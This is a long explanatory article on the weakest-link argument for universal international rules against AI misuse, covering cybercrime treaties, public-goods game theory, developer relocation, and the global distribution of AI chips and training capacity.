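# Permissive states and the case for universal rules against AI misuse

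## What is the weakest-link argument for worldwide rules on AI misuse?

The weakest-link argument is a case for binding international rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Proponents reason that if one state lets developers train dangerous AI models, or publish them for anyone to download, people everywhere can get those models and the laws of stricter states fail. Misuse here means that a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause serious harm. It does not cover accidents, or systems that act against the wishes of the people running them. A state is a weakest-link jurisdiction if its lax rules or weak enforcement let others escape stricter rules elsewhere. Proponents argue that because almost any state might become one, rules against misuse have to bind nearly all states.

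This worry predates modern AI. On 4 May 2000, a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, began spreading by email under the subject line "ILOVEYOU". Anyone who opened the attachment lost files, and the worm mailed itself to every contact in the victim's address book. CNN (2020) reported that it spread across Asia, Europe and North America in five hours, and that the FBI estimated the worm and its variants caused about $10 billion in damage. The British House of Commons had to take its email servers offline.

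Investigators traced the worm to a flat in Manila and to Onel de Guzman, a 23-year-old student whose college had rejected his thesis proposal for a password-stealing program. The Philippines had no law against computer crime, so investigators charged him with theft and under a law normally used for credit-card fraud. In August 2000 the country's Department of Justice dismissed all the charges. According to CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook*, it ruled that the credit-card law did not apply to hacking and that there was too little evidence of theft. A new hacking law, signed in June, could not be applied to acts committed in May. Extradition to the United States also failed, because the treaty covered only acts that both countries could prosecute, a condition called dual criminality. No one was ever tried over the worm, although twenty years later de Guzman admitted to the journalist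 Geoff White that he had written it, as White recounts in Computer Weekly's *Revealed*.

The case clearly shows a legal gap but shows less about prevention. De Guzman lived in the Philippines and had not gone there to escape anyone's rules. A hacking statute would have let a court punish him after the damage, but we can only guess whether it would have stopped him. He went ahead even though his teacher had written "this is illegal", mistakenly, in the margin of his thesis.

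### What the cybercrime treaties did about such gaps

Governments soon accepted that a gap in one state's criminal law is a problem for every state. In January 2001 the UN General Assembly urged states to eliminate safe havens for people who criminally misuse information technology, in a resolution quoted by UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body. That November the Council of Europe, a human-rights and legal body separate from the European Union, opened the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime for signature. Its drafters had started work in 1997, so the worm did not prompt the treaty, but its terms fit the case closely. Parties must criminalize nine kinds of conduct, give their police powers to secure electronic evidence, and help one another with investigations and extradition. One of the offences, data interference, covers planting viruses.

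The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) makes the weakest-link argument when it says that matching national laws "may prevent abuses from being shifted to a Party with a previous lower standard". But a treaty raises the standard only in the states that join it. The Philippines joined in 2018, nearly eighteen years after the worm. The Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) counts 82 parties as of July 2026, not including China or India. That is fewer than half the world's states after almost 25 years.

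The United Nations has since tried for wider reach. Its General Assembly adopted a Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi the following October, according to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories in early December 2026, not including the United States. The convention takes effect after forty states ratify it, and only three had done so. States that ratify can also limit how the convention applies to them. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* page, Vietnam, one of the three, declared that the convention's provisions do not apply directly in its domestic law and that it will treat the convention as a basis for extradition only with parties that do the same.

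Some governments want to add AI to the UN Cybercrime Convention, and UN members are due to meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating a supplementary protocol. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe a Chinese proposal to criminalise the intentional spreading of false information with AI, and a much broader Russian draft that includes the criminal use of AI. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have asked for evidence of a gap first. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention's wording is technology-neutral, so a crime within its scope is still a crime when the offender uses AI.

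Both treaties deal with what a person does with a computer. Neither obliges a state to control who may train or publish a capable AI model. The closest provision in the Budapest Convention is the offence of misuse of devices, which targets programs made or adapted mainly for computer crime. A general-purpose model that can also write malware hardly fits that description.

### Training, publishing and using a model

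The AI models at issue are very large files of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which a computer works through enormous amounts of text or other data and adjusts the weights until the model's output improves. Training requires processing capacity, or compute, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at a given date.

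After training a model, the developer decides how people can use it. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and answer requests over the internet, which lets it screen requests, ban customers and withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights, in which case anyone can download the "open-weight" model and the developer cannot recall the copies. Users can then run the model on their own machines and retrain it, including to undo the training that made it refuse dangerous requests.

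A state can therefore permit or forbid three separate activities: training a dangerous model, publishing its weights, and using it to do harm. These require different resources. Training a frontier model takes buildings, chips and electricity on a scale that few places have and that inspectors can find. Publishing takes little more than the file and an internet connection, and a government matters mainly because the developer is subject to its laws. Using a model requires owning or renting a machine that can run it, which people can do almost anywhere.

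So the number of states that a rule has to reach depends on the activity it covers. A rule on training AI models may need to reach only a few states, but a rule on their use has to reach nearly every state, a problem that countries have been trying to solve through cybercrime treaties since 2001. A state can also be strict about one activity and permissive about another. Suppose a government punishes AI-assisted crime severely but lets its companies publish whatever models they like. Its residents face prosecution if they misuse the models, while people in a hundred other countries have the same files and may face no penalty. Calls for "universal" rules that do not name the activity fail to distinguish these cases.

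### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Misuse of an AI system in one state can do serious harm to people in others.
2. Once a dangerous model is available in one state, people in other states can obtain it.
3. Developers, or the people who want to do harm, can move their activity to whichever state has the laxest rules.
4. At least one state that could host the activity will be lax.
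5. Preventing serious misuse therefore requires binding rules in every such state, or nearly every one.

The ILOVEYOU worm is about as good evidence as a single case can be that cyberattacks cause harm across borders. But some AI misuse is local. If a man uses AI to forge his neighbour's signature, national law can deal with him. The weakest-link argument applies only to harms that cross borders, and a record of serious AI incidents, sorted by where the offender and the victims were, would show how common such harms are.

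The worm also shows, on a small scale, how access spreads. Every victim received a copy of its source code, and CNN reports that altered versions were circulating within hours. Whether AI models spread as easily depends on how often developers publish the weights of their strongest models, how long open models take to match closed ones, and what hardware a downloader needs. If a company in a permissive state keeps its weights private and only sells access, the claim that everyone has the model is weaker, since other governments can try to block the service or the payments.

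Relocation, which economists call regulatory arbitrage, is harder to judge from evidence about AI alone. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to places with fewer restrictions, but it names no developer that has done so. Older industries offer better evidence. Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries they have little to do with, and companies have booked profits in tax havens. The closest thing to a test is whether this activity returned or just moved again when stricter states pushed back.

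The weakest-link argument assumes that some state will be lax. Only a few states have the compute to train powerful models, so the existence of more than 190 states does not make it nearly certain that one of those few will be lax. Checking the assumption for training means looking at those particular states' chips and laws. For publication, it means looking at which governments now let developers release powerful models openly.

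Either premise 2 or premise 3 is enough for the argument, so a critic has to answer both. If anyone can download the weights, misusers don't need to move to a permissive state, and if moving is easy, the weights don't need to leave it. But the conclusion goes further than the premises allow. They establish that a gap leaves some misuse possible, not that rules in thirty or a hundred states achieve nothing. That would follow only if a single gap undid the protection that all the other states' rules provide. The premises also don't show that states could enforce universal rules if they agreed on them.

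The weakest-link argument assumes a person who wants to cause harm and a model capable of helping. People disagree sharply about how likely AI systems are to pursue aims their makers never intended, but the argument doesn't depend on that possibility. A model that follows instructions faithfully is more useful to someone who wants to cause harm than one that disobeys. Training models to refuse harmful requests helps while the developer holds the weights, but someone else who holds them and can retrain the model can remove the refusals.

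### An offshore industry in AI

Brian Nussbaum, a security scholar at the University at Albany and a former intelligence analyst, made an early version of the argument in an essay for the legal publication Lawfare. *Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023) compares AI regulation with the fight against money laundering. Its main example is a firm that wants to swing an election in a neighbouring country with text from a model that has "no protections built-in". Because the firm's home state forbids this, a holding company in Bermuda runs an algorithm licensed from a firm in Ireland, on training data bought from a country with minimal privacy law, in a data centre leased in Brazil, and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. The harm comes from the people who run the model, which follows their instructions throughout, and they place each part of the scheme wherever the law is most convenient.

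Nussbaum's second comparison is with flags of convenience, the practice of registering ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia to avoid costlier rules on safety, tax and labour. He argues that shipowners have built a worldwide system of avoidance even though ships are huge and easy to track, so digital assets should be even harder to constrain. The argument holds for a file of weights but less well for training a frontier model, which requires a data centre that is at least as conspicuous as a ship and cannot be moved. Nussbaum acknowledged that the most effective systems of 2023 were large, expensive and mostly in the hands of firms with much to lose, but he expected such systems to get smaller and spread.

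The essay forecasts by analogy, and its one example from the AI industry does not quite support the forecast. OpenAI temporarily cut off ChatGPT in Italy over a regulatory dispute, so it withdrew from a strict market rather than evading its rules from abroad. Nussbaum foresees a collective effort by technology companies, investigators from several countries, campaign groups, whistleblowers and journalists, which he says may not work very well. He does not conclude that every country must be bound. He also notes that the race to the bottom happens within countries, with Delaware competing for company registrations and South Dakota for trusts. If he is right, a treaty that binds national governments could still leave gaps below the national level.

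### States that will not and states that cannot

Nussbaum's offshore centres are permissive because it is profitable; he observes that small countries do well out of registering other people's ships. The Philippines in 2000 had not chosen to be a refuge for hackers, but its legislature was slow. Cutler (2000), in *Philippines / Cyber Law*, a Voice of America report written the week de Guzman walked free, noted that a bill on electronic commerce had been before the Philippine Congress for four years. After the worm embarrassed the legislature, a law was in place by the end of June.

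Having a law is not enough to keep a state from becoming a safe haven. UNODC's teaching module *Harmonization of laws* explains that safe havens also arise where a state does not adequately enforce its laws, or where its laws diverge from those of other states. Another UNODC module describes countries that lack the trained staff, money and equipment to investigate cybercrime at all. *Countering the Cyber Enforcement Gap*, from the American think tank Third Way, similarly argues that international cooperation on cybercrime has grown faster than the capacity of police forces to carry it out. A government without that capacity can remain a weakest link even if it signs every convention.

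Whether a state is unable or unwilling to enforce rules matters because the remedies differ. A state that lacks the capacity needs draft statutes, training and money, and the Council of Europe runs an office in Romania to supply that kind of help. An unwilling state already has the laws it wants, so other governments have to change what it gains by keeping them, for instance by making access to their markets depend on meeting a standard. Some unwilling governments will have no interest in sheltering anyone. They may simply believe that openly published models do more good than harm, in which case the disagreement is about the evidence. Outsiders cannot always easily tell whether a state is unable or unwilling, since a government that profits from weak enforcement has good reason to claim it lacks staff.

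## When does one permissive state undo everyone else's rules?

Whether one lax state cancels the protection other states provide depends on how all the states' efforts combine. A state's effort here means how strict its rules are and how strictly it enforces them. Economists treat this as a question about public goods, which are benefits, such as flood defence, that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped to pay. Protection from cross-border AI misuse is a public good.

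### Sum, minimum and maximum

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules for turning individual efforts into a total. If x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n members and X is the amount of the public good that all of them get, the rules are:

- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Cuts in carbon emissions work this way, since a tonne counts the same wherever it is saved.
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). The lowest effort sets the level for everyone.
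- Best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ). One state that deflects an asteroid protects the whole planet.

Of the sum, best-shot and weakest-link rules, only the weakest-link rule lets one permissive state undo the work of all the others. Suppose three states make efforts of 9, 9 and 1. The overall result is 19 under the sum, 9 under best shot and 1 under the weakest link. If the third state stops trying, the result falls by about 5% under the sum, stays the same under best shot and drops to zero under the weakest link.

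*Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt, 2013) retells Hirshleifer's example of Anarchia, a low-lying island where each citizen decides how strong a dike to build on his own land. If the weakest dike breaks, the sea floods the whole island.

The economist Scott Barrett uses smallpox eradication in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) as an example of a global public good that depends on the states that do least. As long as the virus circulated in one country, travellers could carry it to others, so even countries that had long been free of smallpox had to guard against it. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Foreign money and staff helped Somalia, one of the world's poorest countries, eliminate the disease. But nobody profited from keeping smallpox in circulation, whereas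 a state might well profit from lax AI rules. The work on smallpox also ended once the virus was gone, while other states would have to keep up their restraint on AI for as long as the models remained dangerous.

Even on Anarchia, the lowest dike does not always determine how well everyone is protected. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks argues that an islander can build a dike around his whole property, including the inland side. In Brooks's example of two people who share a square island, each metre of height then costs him 50% more than it would for a dike along his coast alone, but he is protected however low his neighbour's dike is. The weakest-link rule therefore holds only where members cannot protect themselves separately. Blocking a foreign company's AI service works something like an inland dike, but published weights are much harder to keep out,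 because a single private copy is enough to make more.

Many real problems lie between the sum and the minimum. Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, models keeping out foreign plants and animals as a "weaker-link" good. Effort above the lowest level still helps, but each extra unit helps less. A country with strict border inspections gets some protection even if its neighbour doesn't inspect, though less than if the neighbour did.

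### Matching the lowest effort

One advantage of the weakest-link rule is that it discourages free riding. Under the sum, a state can relax its rules and still enjoy most of the protection that others provide, but under the weakest link it lowers its own protection by doing so. Hirshleifer showed that, compared with the sum, voluntary effort falls short by much less under the weakest link and by more under best shot.

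Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyzes computer systems whose security depends on several people. In the weakest-link case, where the lowest effort determines security, each person matches the others' effort only up to the level he would choose if his effort alone decided the outcome. The person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost therefore sets the level for everyone. If all members are identical, their number makes no difference. If their ratios vary, a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very low one, and reliability falls. By this reasoning, the danger in a world of more than 190 states comes from the differences between them rather than from their number.

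Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules on players who could contribute to a shared good. In one version, the players moved in turn, so the second knew what the first had given. In the other, they chose at the same time. Theory predicted the least free riding under the weakest link and the most under best shot, and the results strongly confirmed this when players moved in turn. When they chose at the same time, they got only part of the way to the best outcome.

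These games had two players, and larger groups do much worse. Cartwright and colleagues describe a standard version in which each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7. If a player picks k and the lowest pick in the group is m, that player earns 0.6 + 0.2m − 0.1k. If everyone picks 7, each earns 1.3. If one player picks 1 and the rest pick 7, that player earns 0.7 and the others earn 0.1 each. Everyone would be better off if all picked 7, but picking 7 is safe only for a player who can trust all the others to do the same. In games with more than three players, that trust usually collapses and picks quickly fall to the minimum.

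Cartwright and colleagues tried to prevent this in groups of four by having one player choose first, in public. Some groups followed a generous leader to a good result, but most did not, and the experimenters mainly blamed the leaders. Cartwright and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a speech urging coordination worked in groups of two but not in groups of ten. In *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025) tested something closer to a treaty by giving players the option of forming an institution, but the groups did not reach the efficient outcome that standard theory predicted.

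The laboratory is in some ways a harsher setting than diplomacy, where governments can negotiate for years and read one another's statutes. Cartwright and colleagues list talking beforehand among the things that reduce failure. But a government can read a foreign statute more easily than it can tell whether anyone enforces it. The experiments give some reason to expect that six states could keep to a strict standard more easily than sixty, even if all of them wanted it.

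### Paying or pressing the state that gains from laxity

All the players in that number game want the same thing. States do not, and Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, work out what follows. In their model, state i receives

Vᵢ = Bᵢ(Q) − Cᵢ(qᵢ), where Q = min(q₁, …, qₙ).

Here qᵢ is the state's own effort, C its cost, and B the benefit from the common level Q. Each state has a level that it would choose if its effort alone set Q, and no agreement can force it above that level. Identical states settle at the best level without any agreement, but when states differ, the least interested one keeps Q below what the others would choose. An agreement that raises Q has to include that state, which would be worse off at the higher level and so would leave. Caparrós and Finus show that without payments between members, no agreement that improves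 on separate action is stable.

A small example with invented numbers shows why payments help. State A gains 4 from each unit of protection and state B gains 1, and an effort of q costs either of them q²/2. Acting alone, A would choose 4 and B would choose 1, so the common level is 1, the lower of the two. A ends up with 3.5 and B with 0.5. Their combined payoff is highest at a level of 2.5, where A has 6.875 but B has −0.625, so B refuses. Since A gains 3.375 from the change and B loses 1.125, any payment from A to B between those amounts leaves both better off. Caparrós and Finus prove that when states differ and can make such payments, at least one stable agreement improves on separate action. They find that even an agreement among all states can be stable.

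In this model, the income a state earns from lax rules counts as a cost of being strict. If every state gains from matching the others, they may need only a common standard and some confidence that everyone keeps to it. A state that benefits from lax rules needs to be compensated for tightening them or to lose something by keeping them.

Both remedies have problems that the model leaves out. Paying states to be strict gives other states a reason to threaten to be lax, and a government can take the money and enforce nothing. As for pressure, *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) finds that linking trade to a public good produces, at best, a coordination game, in which each state's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Trade threats would bring in a holdout only if enough states expected one another to carry them out.

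### Which rule fits which activity

Publishing model weights comes closest to a true minimum, where the most permissive state sets the level of protection for everyone, because people in strict states can download whatever a permissive state allows to be published. For downloaders, it is a best-shot case, because the most capable published model is available to everyone.

A government's lax rules matter here only if a developer under its laws has a dangerous model to publish. If the best developers in the permissive state are a year behind the frontier, restraint elsewhere still delays the danger by a year. This is a "weaker-link" problem, in which the most permissive state's rules matter most but other states' rules still help. It becomes a strict minimum, in which the most permissive state's rules alone set the level of protection, when that state's developers are as good as any or when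 better ones can move there.

For training, only the few states that could host it matter, and the laxest of them sets the effective level of regulation. If there are six such states, a treaty could be complete with just those six members. The risk is that more states become able to host training and the treaty isn't expanded to include them.

Criminal use of models is closer to a sum, at least where the offender and the victims live in the same country. Each police force reduces crime on its own territory, and a neglectful government mostly harms its own residents. Crime across borders is more like a weaker link. In 2000, a gap in Philippine law let the creator of the ILOVEYOU worm go free, but American law could still be used against American hackers. On this view, the Budapest Convention is still worthwhile for its parties, although most states have not joined it.

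### The most optimistic government

Even a careful government that gains nothing from lax rules can be the one that lets a dangerous model out. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine a group of well-meaning people, each able to take a step that affects everybody. Each person estimates, with some error, whether the step would do more good than harm. If they all act on their own estimates, the step goes ahead as soon as one of them judges it beneficial. So the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, and the larger the group, the more that person is likely to overestimate the step's value.

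"The Unilateralist's Curse" describes a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. A government that permits the release of a dangerous model is in the same position as that scientist, because other governments' refusals cannot reverse its decision.

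Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this situation should be slower to act than their own judgement suggests, for instance by pooling their evidence first or by acting only if a majority would. Governments could do some of this without a treaty by sharing safety test results before they allow a release. That would not restrain a government that put its own developers' profits first.

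The curse is also a problem only if release does more harm than good. If publication is beneficial on balance and most governments are too fearful to allow it, the one that permits it benefits everyone. How much harm a mistake does depends on the technology. The extreme case is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", that some inventions could let small groups devastate civilisation.

### Forty states and one refuge

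A calculation with invented numbers shows how much partial coverage achieves. Suppose forty states each have a 2% chance every year of permitting a dangerous release, and that these chances are independent, so one state permitting a release doesn't change the chance that another will. Each state then has a 98% chance of permitting no release in a given year. The chance that all forty permit none is 0.98^40, or about 45%, which leaves a 55% chance of at least one release. Now suppose that states that adopt common rules cut their own chance to 0.1%.

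| States under common rules | Yearly chance in each state outside | Chance of at least one release in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 55% |
| 38 | 2% | 7.5% |
| 39 | 2% | 5.8% |
| 39 | 50%, because developers gather there | 52% |
| All 40 | – | 3.9% |

With thirty-eight of the forty states as members and no relocation, the rules remove most of the danger, so coverage does not have to be universal to be worthwhile. Adding the last two states lowers the risk by less than four percentage points in total.

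How many developers relocate matters much more than how many states have signed. If developers who want to publish dangerous models all move to the last permissive state and raise its chance to 50%, the total is 52%, almost as bad as having no rules anywhere. Even if the last state's chance only doubles, from 2% to about 4%, the risk with thirty-nine members is no lower than it was with thirty-eight and no relocation. Bringing in the last state lowers the risk by only about two points if no developers move there, but by 48 points if they all do.

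Governments often rely on the same evidence, so their mistakes will tend to coincide, which lowers the chance of at least one release. If all forty trusted the same faulty safety test, they would err together or not at all, and that chance would be much closer to one state's 2% than to 55%. But the risk accumulates over time, because nobody can recall published weights. A yearly risk of 7.5% adds up to about 54% over ten years, so partial coverage in this example delays a dangerous release by years but does not prevent it permanently.

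### When developers move

*AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, offers a way to judge how likely relocation is. It models regulation as a three-step game. First, a government regulates what companies do on its territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or evade the law by moving the activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to serve customers in the country they left. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad.

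It is hard for a company that depends on large physical assets to evade a country's rules, because the government can seize the assets or stop the goods at the border. Evasion is much easier with digital products, which a company can supply from anywhere. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where the fair-use doctrine protected it from copyright claims, and Europeans could still use the service. A developer could likewise train a model where the law is lenient and sell access to it elsewhere.

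Even so, Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion relatively rare, partly because companies know that governments can respond. After an American appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give emails stored in Europe to the FBI, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which covers data that American companies hold anywhere. The European Union's AI Act also applies to providers based outside the Union. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers can find opportunities for regulatory arbitrage despite those provisions. Lancieri and colleagues support their judgement with examples but do not measure how often companies move.

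Relocation can also make a state more permissive. Companies that move bring jobs and exports, which give the host government a reason to please them. Lancieri and colleagues describe how Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, prompting Luxembourg and the Netherlands to match its incentives. In the forty-state example, a similar process could raise the last state's chance far above 2% and tempt some of the thirty-nine to leave.

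A permissive state can be a large country. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order that rescinded several of the previous administration's AI safety measures, and Lancieri and colleagues suggest that companies may take it as an invitation to move operations to the United States. If a permissive state already has many of the leading developers, the gap in its rules matters even if almost no one relocates.

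The model describes companies that want customers, so it applies only partly to misuse. A large developer that sells to European businesses has a lot to lose by defying European law, wherever it trains its models. A group that gives its weights away may have no European sales to lose, so a law that applies abroad is hard to enforce against it unless its members or assets come within the jurisdiction.

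When a company withdraws a service from a strict country, people there lose access to it and no longer face whatever risk it posed to them. But if a developer moves abroad and publishes its weights, people in the country it left can still download them. Relocation therefore threatens rules on publication more than rules on training, because a developer that moves its training has to find a new data centre and may have to give up its old customers. How much activity moves is easier to measure for bank deposits, which are as intangible as weights but better recorded.

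## Which states could host dangerous training?

Training a frontier model takes chips, electricity and engineers who can keep the run going for months, and these can come from different countries. A Chinese company can send its engineers to a Malaysian data centre full of American-designed chips, which gives three governments some leverage over what happens there. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies based in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but activity on Swiss soil to only one. For Vietnam, it links companies to one position and activity on Vietnamese territory to four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of connection establishes government control.

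The number of possible hosts depends on whether one counts the states that have the chips or the states where the companies training on them are based.

### Where the chips are

Most AI chips are in the United States. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, uses customs records to estimate where chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. An older Epoch AI figure, for large clusters of chips in May 2025, gave China 15%. But the older data covered only 10–20% of the world's cluster capacity, as Pilz, Rahman and colleagues acknowledge in *GPU Clusters*, so the difference doesn't mean that China's share has fallen. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe has roughly 5%.

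ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that University of Oxford researchers found AI chips in 33 countries in a census of nine large cloud companies. Of these countries, 24 had chips suited to training, and the other nine had only chips for running finished models. Brazil was the only South American country and South Africa the only African one. The census leaves out smaller cloud companies and data centres that firms build for their own use, so the true number of countries is probably higher. But the census counts a country even if it has only one site, and many of the 24 may have far too few chips to train a frontier model.

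Fewer countries own data centres than host them. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries pass the Oxford team's strictest test, which requires a domestic company to run the data centre. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. American law can apply to those companies' data centres abroad, as the CLOUD Act already does to data stored there. But according to Epoch AI, much of the world's AI compute is outside the top laboratories, so a rule aimed only at the best-known AI developers would miss it.

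Counting the states where developers are based gives the smallest number of possible hosts. In a dashboard by Poleg, which draws on Epoch's database of notable models, developers in the United States and China account for nearly all the computing that has gone into recent frontier models. The dashboard sorts models by the developer's country, so it doesn't show where the training took place.

Training a dangerous capability takes a certain amount of computing power, however much the United States has. A country's share of the world's AI chips can therefore mislead, because a small share may still be a lot of chips. Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, equates 660,000 H100-equivalents with roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about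 22 million. A country with 1% would have had 220,000. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so a country can keep the same small share and still add far more capacity each year.

### Governments that want their own models

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Its first edition listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter article by one of the index's authors. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026. Most of these projects build data centres or other infrastructure, and many of the rest adapt a foreign model whose weights are already public.

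CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts about 63 model projects, of which 21 train a model from scratch. All of these are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds of the models have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. CNAS says the number of from-scratch models has roughly doubled every year. That pace may not have lasted, because the report's first edition, with data to January 2026, already counted 17 such projects and four more that were partly from scratch.

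One of the larger projects shows how little hardware a respectable model now needs. In December 2025, a group led by SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, released a model with 519 billion parameters. CNAS records that it trained for about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. That is 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours, which would have cost $5 million to $8 million at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, before salaries and failed experiments.

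A second method gives a similar answer. The model uses 33 billion of its parameters for any one word, and it trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six times the product of these two numbers, or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* puts the cost of 10²³ operations at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so twenty times as many should cost at least several million.

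If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, 1,536 chips need about 2.3 megawatts. Europe 2031 lists only data centres of 10 megawatts or more. An inspector could easily overlook a 2.3-megawatt site.

Many governments could afford such a site. CNAS lists an Abu Dhabi project with a $3.54 billion budget and more than 4,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, in a data centre operated by the American company Oracle. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the traceable investment in the index, and the ten biggest spenders account for about 90%. The largest planned sites in Europe, in France and Portugal, would each draw about a gigawatt.

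A state may need more than money and chips to run its own AI project. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo on a specialist workshop, notes that many national projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. A state that rents out its data centre doesn't need either, because the customer supplies both.

### Training in a rented data centre

Chinese developers have been such customers for some time. The United States restricts exports of the best AI chips to China, so companies there rent the same chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated that rented foreign data centres would supply about 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later. About three-quarters of the rented capacity is in South-East Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.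 These figures are rough. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports that the institute calls such capacity hard to measure because cloud companies rarely say who their customers are.

Much of the data centre construction is in Malaysia, especially in the state of Johor, where electricity is cheap and undersea cables are close by. Alibaba's cloud business has six data centres in the country, and TikTok's parent company uses capacity in Johor. Zuhair's *After Smuggling Chips, China’s AI Engineers Now Sneak Hard Drives Into Malaysia* describes how some engineers carried their data there on hard drives in suitcases, rather than sending it over a network, and trained models on rented Nvidia chips.

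*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) mentions claims that Moonshot trained partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the claims entirely unfounded, and they remain unproven.

These companies were getting round a foreign government's export controls, not avoiding a safety law at home, so their example is weak evidence of how many developers would move training abroad to avoid such a law. It does show that moving is practical, since a developer can rent a data centre in another country and keep its staff and headquarters where they are.

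In April 2026, Epoch noted that American rules generally allowed Chinese customers to use chips outside China if they were not on a sanctions list and did not intend a forbidden use. The House of Representatives passed a bill against the practice, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, according to *Geopolitics & The Chip Wars*. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a new rule. NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries* reports that companies will need a licence to ship top AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and that data centres anywhere will need one to rent large amounts of AI compute to Chinese firms. American companies can keep receiving chips without a licence if they file monthly reports. The rule takes effect once the government publishes it in the Federal Register.

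The rental rule covers companies linked to a group of countries that also includes Russia, Iran and North Korea, and it makes data-centre operators check more carefully who owns and controls their customers. The rule is only as good as those checks, and a shell company of the kind Nussbaum imagined is an obvious way around them. Because the rule sorts customers by nationality, a developer from a country outside the group can still rent the same chips to train a dangerous model.

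### Few chip makers, many smugglers

The United States can set rules for data centres in Johor because almost everyone buys from the same suppliers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks advanced wafers and packaging for the leading chip designers, and the Taiwanese company TSMC supplies both. The most advanced designs rely on American technology, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade. Nvidia alone supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine any such project outside China without American technology.

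China makes its own AI chips but has few to spare. Epoch estimates that Huawei, its main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. So for now, a state that wants to host frontier training needs either American consent or smuggled chips. This gives the United States leverage over states that refuse universal rules, though it has used its export controls mainly to keep chips from China, not to make training safer.

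Epoch estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch based this estimate on two calculations. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, then allowed for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. Separately, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by how much each was likely to sell, which gave a median of about 700,000.

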